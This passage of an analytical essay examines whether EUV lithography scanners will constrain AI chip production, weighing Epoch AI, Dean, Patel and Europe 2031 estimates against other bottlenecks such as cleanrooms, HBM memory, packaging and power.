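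Epoch AI then divided the use of each component by its total supply. For logic, the supply is the wafer count it derived from TSMC's revenue. For CoWoS, it interpolated between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. It measured HBM in dollars, using memory makers' estimates of the market's size.

| Component | Four designers, 2024 | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
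|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and below | 7.1% | about 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS packaging | 98% (fourth quarter) | about 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 66% | about 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

AI chips used nearly all of the specialised packaging and memory but only a tenth of the advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple used more 3 nm wafers than the four designers combined.

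Another Epoch AI analysis, which uses a longer manufacturing lag of 16 weeks, put the four designers' share of logic wafers for 2025 at about 12%. The difference is mostly in the total, which is 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers instead of 3.8 million because the longer lag moves the year's supply back to a time when TSMC was making fewer wafers. Both analyses imply that the four designers used around 400,000 wafers.

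The disagreement about 2024 is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both years, which would mean AI's share did not grow. The 7.1% figure is more credible because it fits Epoch AI's own estimate that the designers spent $3.1 billion on logic in 2024. At $17,500 per wafer, that buys about 177,000 wafers, or 7.1% of the 2.5 million made that year.

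To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI ran its model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible, so the estimate for HBM may be slightly high. Outside estimates for packaging and memory agree well with Epoch AI's. For example, JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000. The logic share matters most for EUV, but there are fewer outside figures to compare it with. SemiAnalysis's count supports the estimate of 3 nm wafer supply, but not the estimate of how many of those wafers went into AI chips.

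The 10% also leaves out a good deal of AI hardware, because Epoch AI doesn't count the CPUs and network chips that surround the processors, or the chips of smaller designers such as Microsoft and Meta. Chiam and colleagues include CPUs and network chips, and estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are much higher mainly because AI processors are moving to 3 nm, while most of those sold in 2025 used the 5 nm family.

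AI's share of EUV exposures also depends on memory. At 14 to 20 exposures each, the roughly 380,000 AI logic wafers made in 2025 needed 5 to 8 million exposures, about a tenth of all EUV exposures for logic. The release carried by EnergyNow puts AI's share of all EUV exposures that year at 20% to 25%. If both figures are right, HBM and the chips that Epoch AI leaves out must have used more EUV capacity than the AI processors.

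### Forecasts without scanners

Until recently, the best-known forecasts of AI computing did not count scanners. In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that the world was making 100,000 to 330,000 leading-edge wafers a month and that output would grow 5% to 20% a year. That gave 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030, of which about 20% would go to AI processors.

Epoch AI based the growth rate on TSMC's past spending. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC increased its capital spending by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8% a year. Epoch AI calculated that capacity might grow by 27% a year if spending grew by 50% a year, but settled on a lower range. It expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and HBM.

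For an upper bound, Epoch AI also assumed that TSMC would use all its capacity at 5 nm and below for AI processors until 2030. The computing available for training AI models would then be about ten times as high as in Epoch AI's main forecast. Like Patel's calculation, this assigns all the capacity to AI, but the limit is a projected number of wafers instead of a number of machines.

Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 is similar. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027, even if their production doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. Because TSMC was also expanding by about 15% a year, Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit growth in the amount of AI silicon to 65% a year until then, and a shortage of wafers to slow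 it to about 25% a year afterward.

Both forecasts would have projected more wafers if they had used a limit based on scanners. Under ASML's current plans, the world's EUV capacity grows by about 30% a year from 2026 to 2028. Even if memory takes a larger share and each wafer needs more exposures, that leaves room for logic wafer output to grow by about 20% a year. Actual output grew even faster, by 53% from 2024 to 2025 according to Epoch AI's later figures, though much of this probably came from fuller use of existing fabs.

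TSMC told Taipei Times (2026) and other media that capacity for its newest process, 2 nm, would grow by 70% a year in 2027 and 2028. This rate is a poor guide to growth in total capacity, because a new process grows fast from a small base and partly replaces older ones. TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which Epoch AI and Dean expected to be one of the main limits, is growing by 90% a year from 2022 to 2027.

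The growth rate of wafer supply matters more if AI's use of silicon grows slowly. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* shows that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Dean estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same area of silicon, so the amount of AI silicon would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to keep up this pace. At that rate, AI processors would go from using 10% of advanced wafers in 2025 to needing all of them during 2028, whether wafer supply grew by 15% or 30% a year. If the amount of AI silicon grew by only 65% a year, AI processors would need all advanced wafers in 2031 if supply grew by 15% a year, and in about 2034 if it grew by 30%.

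Once AI processors use every advanced wafer, their production can grow only as fast as the wafer supply. With 30% more wafers a year and Dean's rate of chip improvement, the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.75-fold a year. That would be a sharp slowdown, but growth would still be rapid. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) forecast that existing trends would continue until 2030 and listed a chip shortage as one of the more credible reasons why they might not.

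### A forecast with scanners

Europe 2031 is one of the first forecasts to use EUV capacity as an upper bound. It adopts Patel's figure of 700 scanners and calculates that the world could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI hardware from 2026 to 2031 if every scanner served AI. This doesn't conflict with Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts, which covers only one year. Adding up Patel's scanner counts for the start of each of the six years and dividing by 3.5 gives almost the same range.

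The paper then assumes that half of EUV capacity might go to AI, which would allow 390 to 430 gigawatts. It forecasts a world total of about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Adding those 340 gigawatts would take roughly 40% of the six years' EUV capacity. It also forecasts that growth will slow from a factor of 2.2 a year to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of EUV. According to the paper, forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also predicts a slowdown.

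| Forecast | Growth in advanced wafers | Share of advanced capacity for AI | Main limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 5% to 20% a year | about 20% of wafers | packaging and HBM |
| Dean, 2025 | about 15% a year | up to 40% of wafers by 2027 | packaging and HBM, then wafers after 2027 |
| Europe 2031 | follows from the number of scanners | up to 50% of EUV capacity | supply chain, mainly EUV |

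Europe 2031 uses the same 3.5 scanners per gigawatt as Patel, so it does not independently support Patel's estimate. With twice as much DRAM, a gigawatt would take 4.8 scanners. Half of the world's EUV capacity would then support about 285 to 315 gigawatts over the six years, less than the 340 that the forecast requires.

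## Whether EUV scanners are the limit on AI chip supply

A count of scanners puts an upper bound on AI hardware even if the world never comes near it. Patel's claim that scanners will become the main constraint on AI computing by 2028 or 2029 is stronger. It requires five things to be true:

1. Competitive AI chips need EUV.
2. ASML can't deliver scanners much faster than it plans to before about 2030.
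3. The scanners already in fabs can't produce much more than they do now.
4. AI can't take much more capacity from phones and PCs.
5. Nothing else that AI hardware needs runs short first.

The second premise has the best support. The fifth was false in 2026 by Patel's own account, because chipmakers did not have enough buildings to put scanners in.

### Premise 1: competitive AI chips need EUV

TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI processor of the early 2020s, on a 7 nm process without EUV. A DUV scanner can't print lines less than about 72 nm apart, measured center to center, but the fins of a 7 nm transistor are about 30 nm apart. The fab therefore prints lines 120 nm apart and doubles their number twice, reducing the spacing to 60 nm and then to 30 nm. Further exposures cut the lines to length, and each layer of contact holes takes about three masks.

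According to Jones's figures, making chips without EUV adds 14 exposures at 7 nm, which keep each wafer in the fab three weeks longer. At 5 nm, it adds 41 masks and about two months.

China can't buy EUV scanners, so its chipmakers use DUV scanners instead. ASML supplied the scanners for all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity, according to Patel. Huawei has partly made up for the older process by putting two dies in each Ascend processor package instead of one. Chips made with the older process also use more electricity, and Europe 2031's estimates of China's share of AI computing imply that China uses about 2.5 times as much power as the rest of the world for the same work. The gap for Chinese-made chips alone may be larger, since some of the chips in China are imports. China's output is a poor guide to how many chips DUV could produce elsewhere, because export controls also restrict the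 memory and other equipment that China can buy.

Patel's interviewer asked whether the West could fall back on 7 nm chips if EUV ran short. The A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while a Blackwell processor performs between 1,000 and 2,000 trillion. But Blackwell has two large dies and the A100 has one, so each Blackwell die is only 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast as the A100's.

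Patel replied that raw speed understates the loss, because large AI models run on many chips at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, ran one of its models on groups of 160 processors. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. With larger transistors, less of the model fits on each chip, so more data has to travel over the slower links between chips and racks.

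Patel's main example, the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell, shows that raw speed is a bad guide to performance. But both generations use the same node, so the example gives little evidence of how much a coarser node reduces performance. Patel accepts that a new 7 nm chip could have some of Blackwell's improvements too, but he thinks others can't be carried back to that node.

A bigger problem for the fallback is the small amount of 7 nm capacity. The interviewer assumed about 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year, and suggested that these could add 50 to 100 gigawatts. At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, they would add about 33 gigawatts, if the chips from a 7 nm wafer drew as much power as those from a 3 nm wafer. If the 7 nm wafer's chips also did a third as much computing, the whole supply would provide as much computing as about 11 gigawatts of Rubin systems.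 That would be a large addition today, but only about 5% of what 700 scanners could support in 2030.

Chipmakers could build new 7 nm fabs, but those would need immersion DUV scanners. These were also in limited supply in January 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript of an ASML results call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The chips would still need memory, which accounts for two fifths of the EUV exposures in a gigawatt of Rubin systems. Memory makers could also go back to DUV, since Micron once made the densest DRAM without EUV, but that would require even more DUV scanners.

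Patel does not rule out a return to 7 nm. He thinks companies may accept the higher cost and power use of older chips if computing becomes valuable enough. The best AI chips require EUV, but a shortage of it would make less advanced chips worth building.

### Premise 2: ASML can't deliver many more scanners before 2030

Paying ASML more ought to solve this problem, because Patel estimates that $1.2 billion of scanners can support a gigawatt of AI capacity, worth $50 billion, every year. If ASML doubled its prices to fund a faster expansion, the gigawatt would cost only 2.4% more, even if the whole increase were charged to a single year's hardware. The $1.2 billion may also be a little high. Patel assumes that each scanner costs $300 million to $400 million, but ASML earned €11.6 billion from 48 EUV scanners in 2025, or about €240 million each, according to figures transcribed by Statementdog.

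Patel says scanner production is limited because the supply chain is slow and the companies in it don't believe in the demand. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. Each has its own network of specialised suppliers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the optics, and training more takes a long time.

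These companies have lived through several booms and busts, so each tends to build for somewhat less demand than its customer predicts. These reductions compound along the supply chain. If four companies in a row each prepare for 90% of what their customer asks for, the last prepares for only 66% of the original demand.

ASML has become less cautious since Patel's March 2026 interview. In October it was considering making perhaps a dozen more scanners than the 110 it had planned for 2028, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters story. Fouquet said ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor.

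ASML has also moved some of the risk of a bust onto its customers by asking for down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Patel had suggested a similar arrangement in March, in which an investor could pay ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten scanners two years later, then sell that right once others noticed the shortage. He doubted ASML would agree. By October, ASML was declining orders for 2029 and 2030 even from established customers, because it did not want to sell out before other customers had decided what they needed.

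Faster expansion would still do little for 2030, because most of that year's scanners are already in fabs or in ASML's plans. If ASML delivers 110 scanners a year in 2028 and 2029, installation takes six months, and no scanners are retired, an average of about 690 would be in place during 2030. Doubling deliveries to 220 in 2029 would raise that average by 16%, to about 800. Rated capacity would rise slightly more, by about a fifth, because the added scanners would be faster than average. Such a doubling is unlikely, since the first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven is not due to open until 2029. A decision to expand now could make a large difference by the mid-2030s.

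China is trying to build its own EUV scanners. Patel expects it to have working machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML had a working form of EUV in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. At the same pace, a machine that first worked in 2030 would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037.

Patel is more confident about Chinese DUV scanners. He thinks China will be able to make them entirely from domestic parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he admits the number is a guess. These scanners would help China replace imports and expand its 7 nm production, but they would not relieve a shortage of EUV scanners.

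A different technology could also make ASML's output less important. Some companies want to use particle accelerators as light sources for EUV or even shorter wavelengths. Patel thinks this could eventually disrupt the industry, but the machines are huge and complicated. He thinks a simple, easily mass-produced replacement for EUV is very unlikely by 2030.

### Premise 3: existing scanners can't produce much more

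Production estimates for 2025 are evidence against the idea that EUV scanners limit AI chip supply, since the scanners that print logic seem to have reached only about 30% of their rated output. If the 300 scanners available for production in 2026 each went from 500,000 exposures a year to 750,000, they would add 75 million exposures a year. Adding that many at the lower rate would take 150 more scanners, which ASML would need more than two years to deliver at its 2026 pace.

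Much of the unused scanner capacity is at logic makers other than TSMC, where it is harder to use for AI chips. Raising the output of their 50 or so scanners from an estimated 120,000 exposures a year each to 500,000 would provide enough exposures for the logic in about 16 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year. For comparison, Patel expected the whole United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. To use those exposures, a customer with a chip designed for TSMC's process would have to redesign it for Intel's or Samsung's and trust the new supplier's yield.

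TSMC could probably get more exposures from each scanner too, but the gain would be smaller than its estimated 2025 average of 410,000 to 540,000 suggests, because of queueing and because that estimate leaves out early work on 2 nm. Patel's figure of 200 gigawatts already includes some of the improvement, because he assumes 591,000 exposures from every scanner in the world. Raising that to 750,000 would increase his total by 27%.

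Fabs are trying to get more out of their machines. On its July call, ASML described strong demand for upgrades to all its EUV and immersion models and said it would develop more of them, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This demand could mean that scanners are scarce, but it could also come from fabs that have run out of floor space, since an upgrade raises output without taking up more room.

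The world's total stock of EUV scanners probably doesn't limit the supply of AI chips. The claim is closer to true of the scanners that can print the chips Nvidia wants in the next year or two.

### Premise 4: AI can't take much more capacity from phones and PCs

According to Patel, AI chip output could grow quickly in recent years partly because chipmakers shifted capacity from phone and PC chips, and that source is now exhausted. Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK hynix.

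This describes TSMC's 3 nm process fairly well, since Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of its output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Patel's interviewer cited another SemiAnalysis figure, which puts Nvidia's share alone at more than 70% by 2027. Apple used most of the 3 nm capacity in 2025, according to Patel, and is now moving to 2 nm.

AI's share of all wafers at 5 nm and below is much lower than its share of 3 nm wafers. At 2025 volumes, 60% of 3 nm output is about 22% of all wafers at 5 nm and below, and 86% is about 32%. AI processors still made at 5 nm would add a few points, and growth since 2025 changes the totals, but phones, PCs and other products still use well over half of these wafers.

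Enverus estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV exposures in 2025, including those for memory. If that share rose to 50%, the upper end of the range in Europe 2031, AI would get at least twice as many exposures without any new scanners.

One obstacle is that capacity on one process can't immediately be used for another. Patel says that TSMC's 2 nm process is so far suitable only for mobile chips, though AI chips will move to it later. He also says that TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to CPUs before AI accelerators, because the CPU business is steadier, even though AI is growing faster. When Google asked for many more wafers in late 2025, TSMC reportedly offered only 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel inferred this from supply-chain data and says he does not know exactly what happened.

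Memory prices are already pushing some consumer products out of the market. Patel estimates that phone memory has gone from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. Makers of cheaper phones have less profit to absorb the increase. SemiAnalysis projected that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027.

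Most of the lost sales would be of cheap and mid-range phones. That would free some DRAM for AI, but few of the 3 nm wafers that the newest AI processors need, because these phones mostly use chips made on older processes. AI companies can probably also outbid the makers of expensive phones and laptops, but they will get that capacity over several years, as contracts expire and chip designs move to new nodes.

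### Premise 5: nothing else runs short first

EUV scanners have not so far been the limit on AI chip production. When the H100 was Nvidia's leading processor, demand for phones, PCs and ordinary servers was so weak that TSMC's 5 nm fabs ran at less than 70% of capacity. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers. In 2025, AI accounted for a large share of packaging and HBM use, and Epoch AI concluded from this that these two were the main limits.

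In 2026, the shortage moved to cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which fabs make chips. Patel says they are the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking in both 2026 and 2027. ASML's January results call supports this. An analyst estimated that ASML had orders for about 114 standard EUV scanners, and asked why its sales forecast implied only about 56 deliveries in 2026. Dassen thought 114 was a bit high, and said the forecast's range depended largely on how quickly customers finished their fabs, but also on ASML's ability to speed up production. By July, ASML had raised its plan for the year to about 65 scanners.

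Memory makers are the furthest behind in building fabs. They lost money in 2023 and stopped construction, and resumed only after prices had risen sharply. Patel expects no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chips. More scanners would not help memory makers much until they have the fab space to install them.

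AI designers can't easily get around the memory shortage by using ordinary DRAM, even though a wafer of it holds three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. A processor's memory connects along its edges, where space is limited. One stack of the HBM in a Rubin processor moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. With ordinary DRAM, the processor would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. Patel thinks few customers want slower AI, even at a much lower price.

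| Possible limit | Evidence | How quickly it can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanrooms | the main limit in chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, according to Patel | a fab takes two to three years to build |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers | AI takes just under 60% in 2026, and TSMC had little more to offer Google | by converting other lines, or as new fabs open |
| Memory | ASML's customers expected tight supply until at least the end of 2026 | few new fabs before late 2027 |
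| Packaging | AI used about 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 | fairly quickly, because the process is simpler |
| Power and data centres | Patel expects the shortage to ease, but some investors still worry | less than a year for a data centre, longer for some power equipment |
| EUV scanners | ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 | first phase of a new ASML site in 2029 |

People disagree most about whether power is a bottleneck. Patel thinks it will no longer be a major one in a couple of years, and Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Reuters in October that limited power and concerns about financing could both hurt ASML. Either could slow orders for AI chips before the number of scanners limits supply.

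Patel's interviewer remarked that the supposed bottleneck changes every year, and that companies have usually found a way around it. For example, when the grid could not supply new data centres fast enough, their owners installed gas turbines on site. Patel replied that the earlier shortages were in things that are relatively quick to build. As companies fix those shortages, the slowest part of the supply chain remains, which he thinks is ASML.

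The reply is stronger against packaging and power than against cleanrooms, because a fab also takes years to build. The chipmakers who pay for fabs have been through the same busts as ASML's suppliers, and Patel himself says that few companies in the supply chain believe in the demand he expects. If chipmakers remain cautious while ASML expands by 30% a year, cleanrooms could still be the limit in 2028, and ASML would have scanners that its customers weren't ready to install.

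### What would show that scanners are the limit

If a finished cleanroom stood partly empty for lack of EUV scanners, with its other machines installed and customers waiting for its chips, that would be strong evidence that scanners limit the supply of AI chips. Scanners sitting in storage because no building was ready for them would be evidence against it. The situation in early 2026 was closer to the second case.

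A long queue for scanners would show that scanners are the limit on chip supply only if it consisted of customers who could install a scanner immediately but can't get one. In January, ASML had orders for roughly twice as many scanners as it expected to deliver, but customers' building schedules were a large part of the reason. Customers also order early, and order more than they need, when they expect a shortage.

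Scanner prices are a more reliable sign of scarcity, because buyers have to pay them. According to Patel, ASML has never raised the price of a scanner by more than it improved the machine. ASML has said it will benefit from price increases in 2027 and 2028. If those increases are much larger than the gain in speed, or if used scanners start selling for more than new ones, buyers must be paying for scarcity. A modest increase could reflect higher costs or better machines.

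If scanners were the limit, fabs would also run them close to the practical ceiling and pay extra to save exposures, for example by using High-NA for layers where it costs more but saves scanner time. If ASML reported a total exposure count that still averaged around 400,000 per scanner, that would mean many owners had spare capacity.

ASML's statements have changed during 2026. In April, ASML (2026) reported that demand for chips was outpacing supply, a statement that did not identify the cause of the shortage. That month, Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". By October, he had conceded that it would fall short, and Han Dieperink of the wealth manager Aureus, which owns ASML shares, told Reuters that ASML was now the bottleneck.

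TSMC, ASML's most important customer for EUV, had said in July that it did not expect equipment shortages to limit its expansion, KSL reports. That is hard to reconcile with TD Cowen's estimate that TSMC will get fewer scanners in 2027 than it wants. TSMC may have meant only its near-term plans, or it may be counting on upgrades to make up the difference. The bank's estimate could also be wrong. If TSMC delays a fab in 2027 or 2028 because its scanners are late, Patel's forecast will have come true roughly on schedule. If ASML has to push back deliveries because the fabs aren't ready, something other than scanners will still be limiting chip supply.
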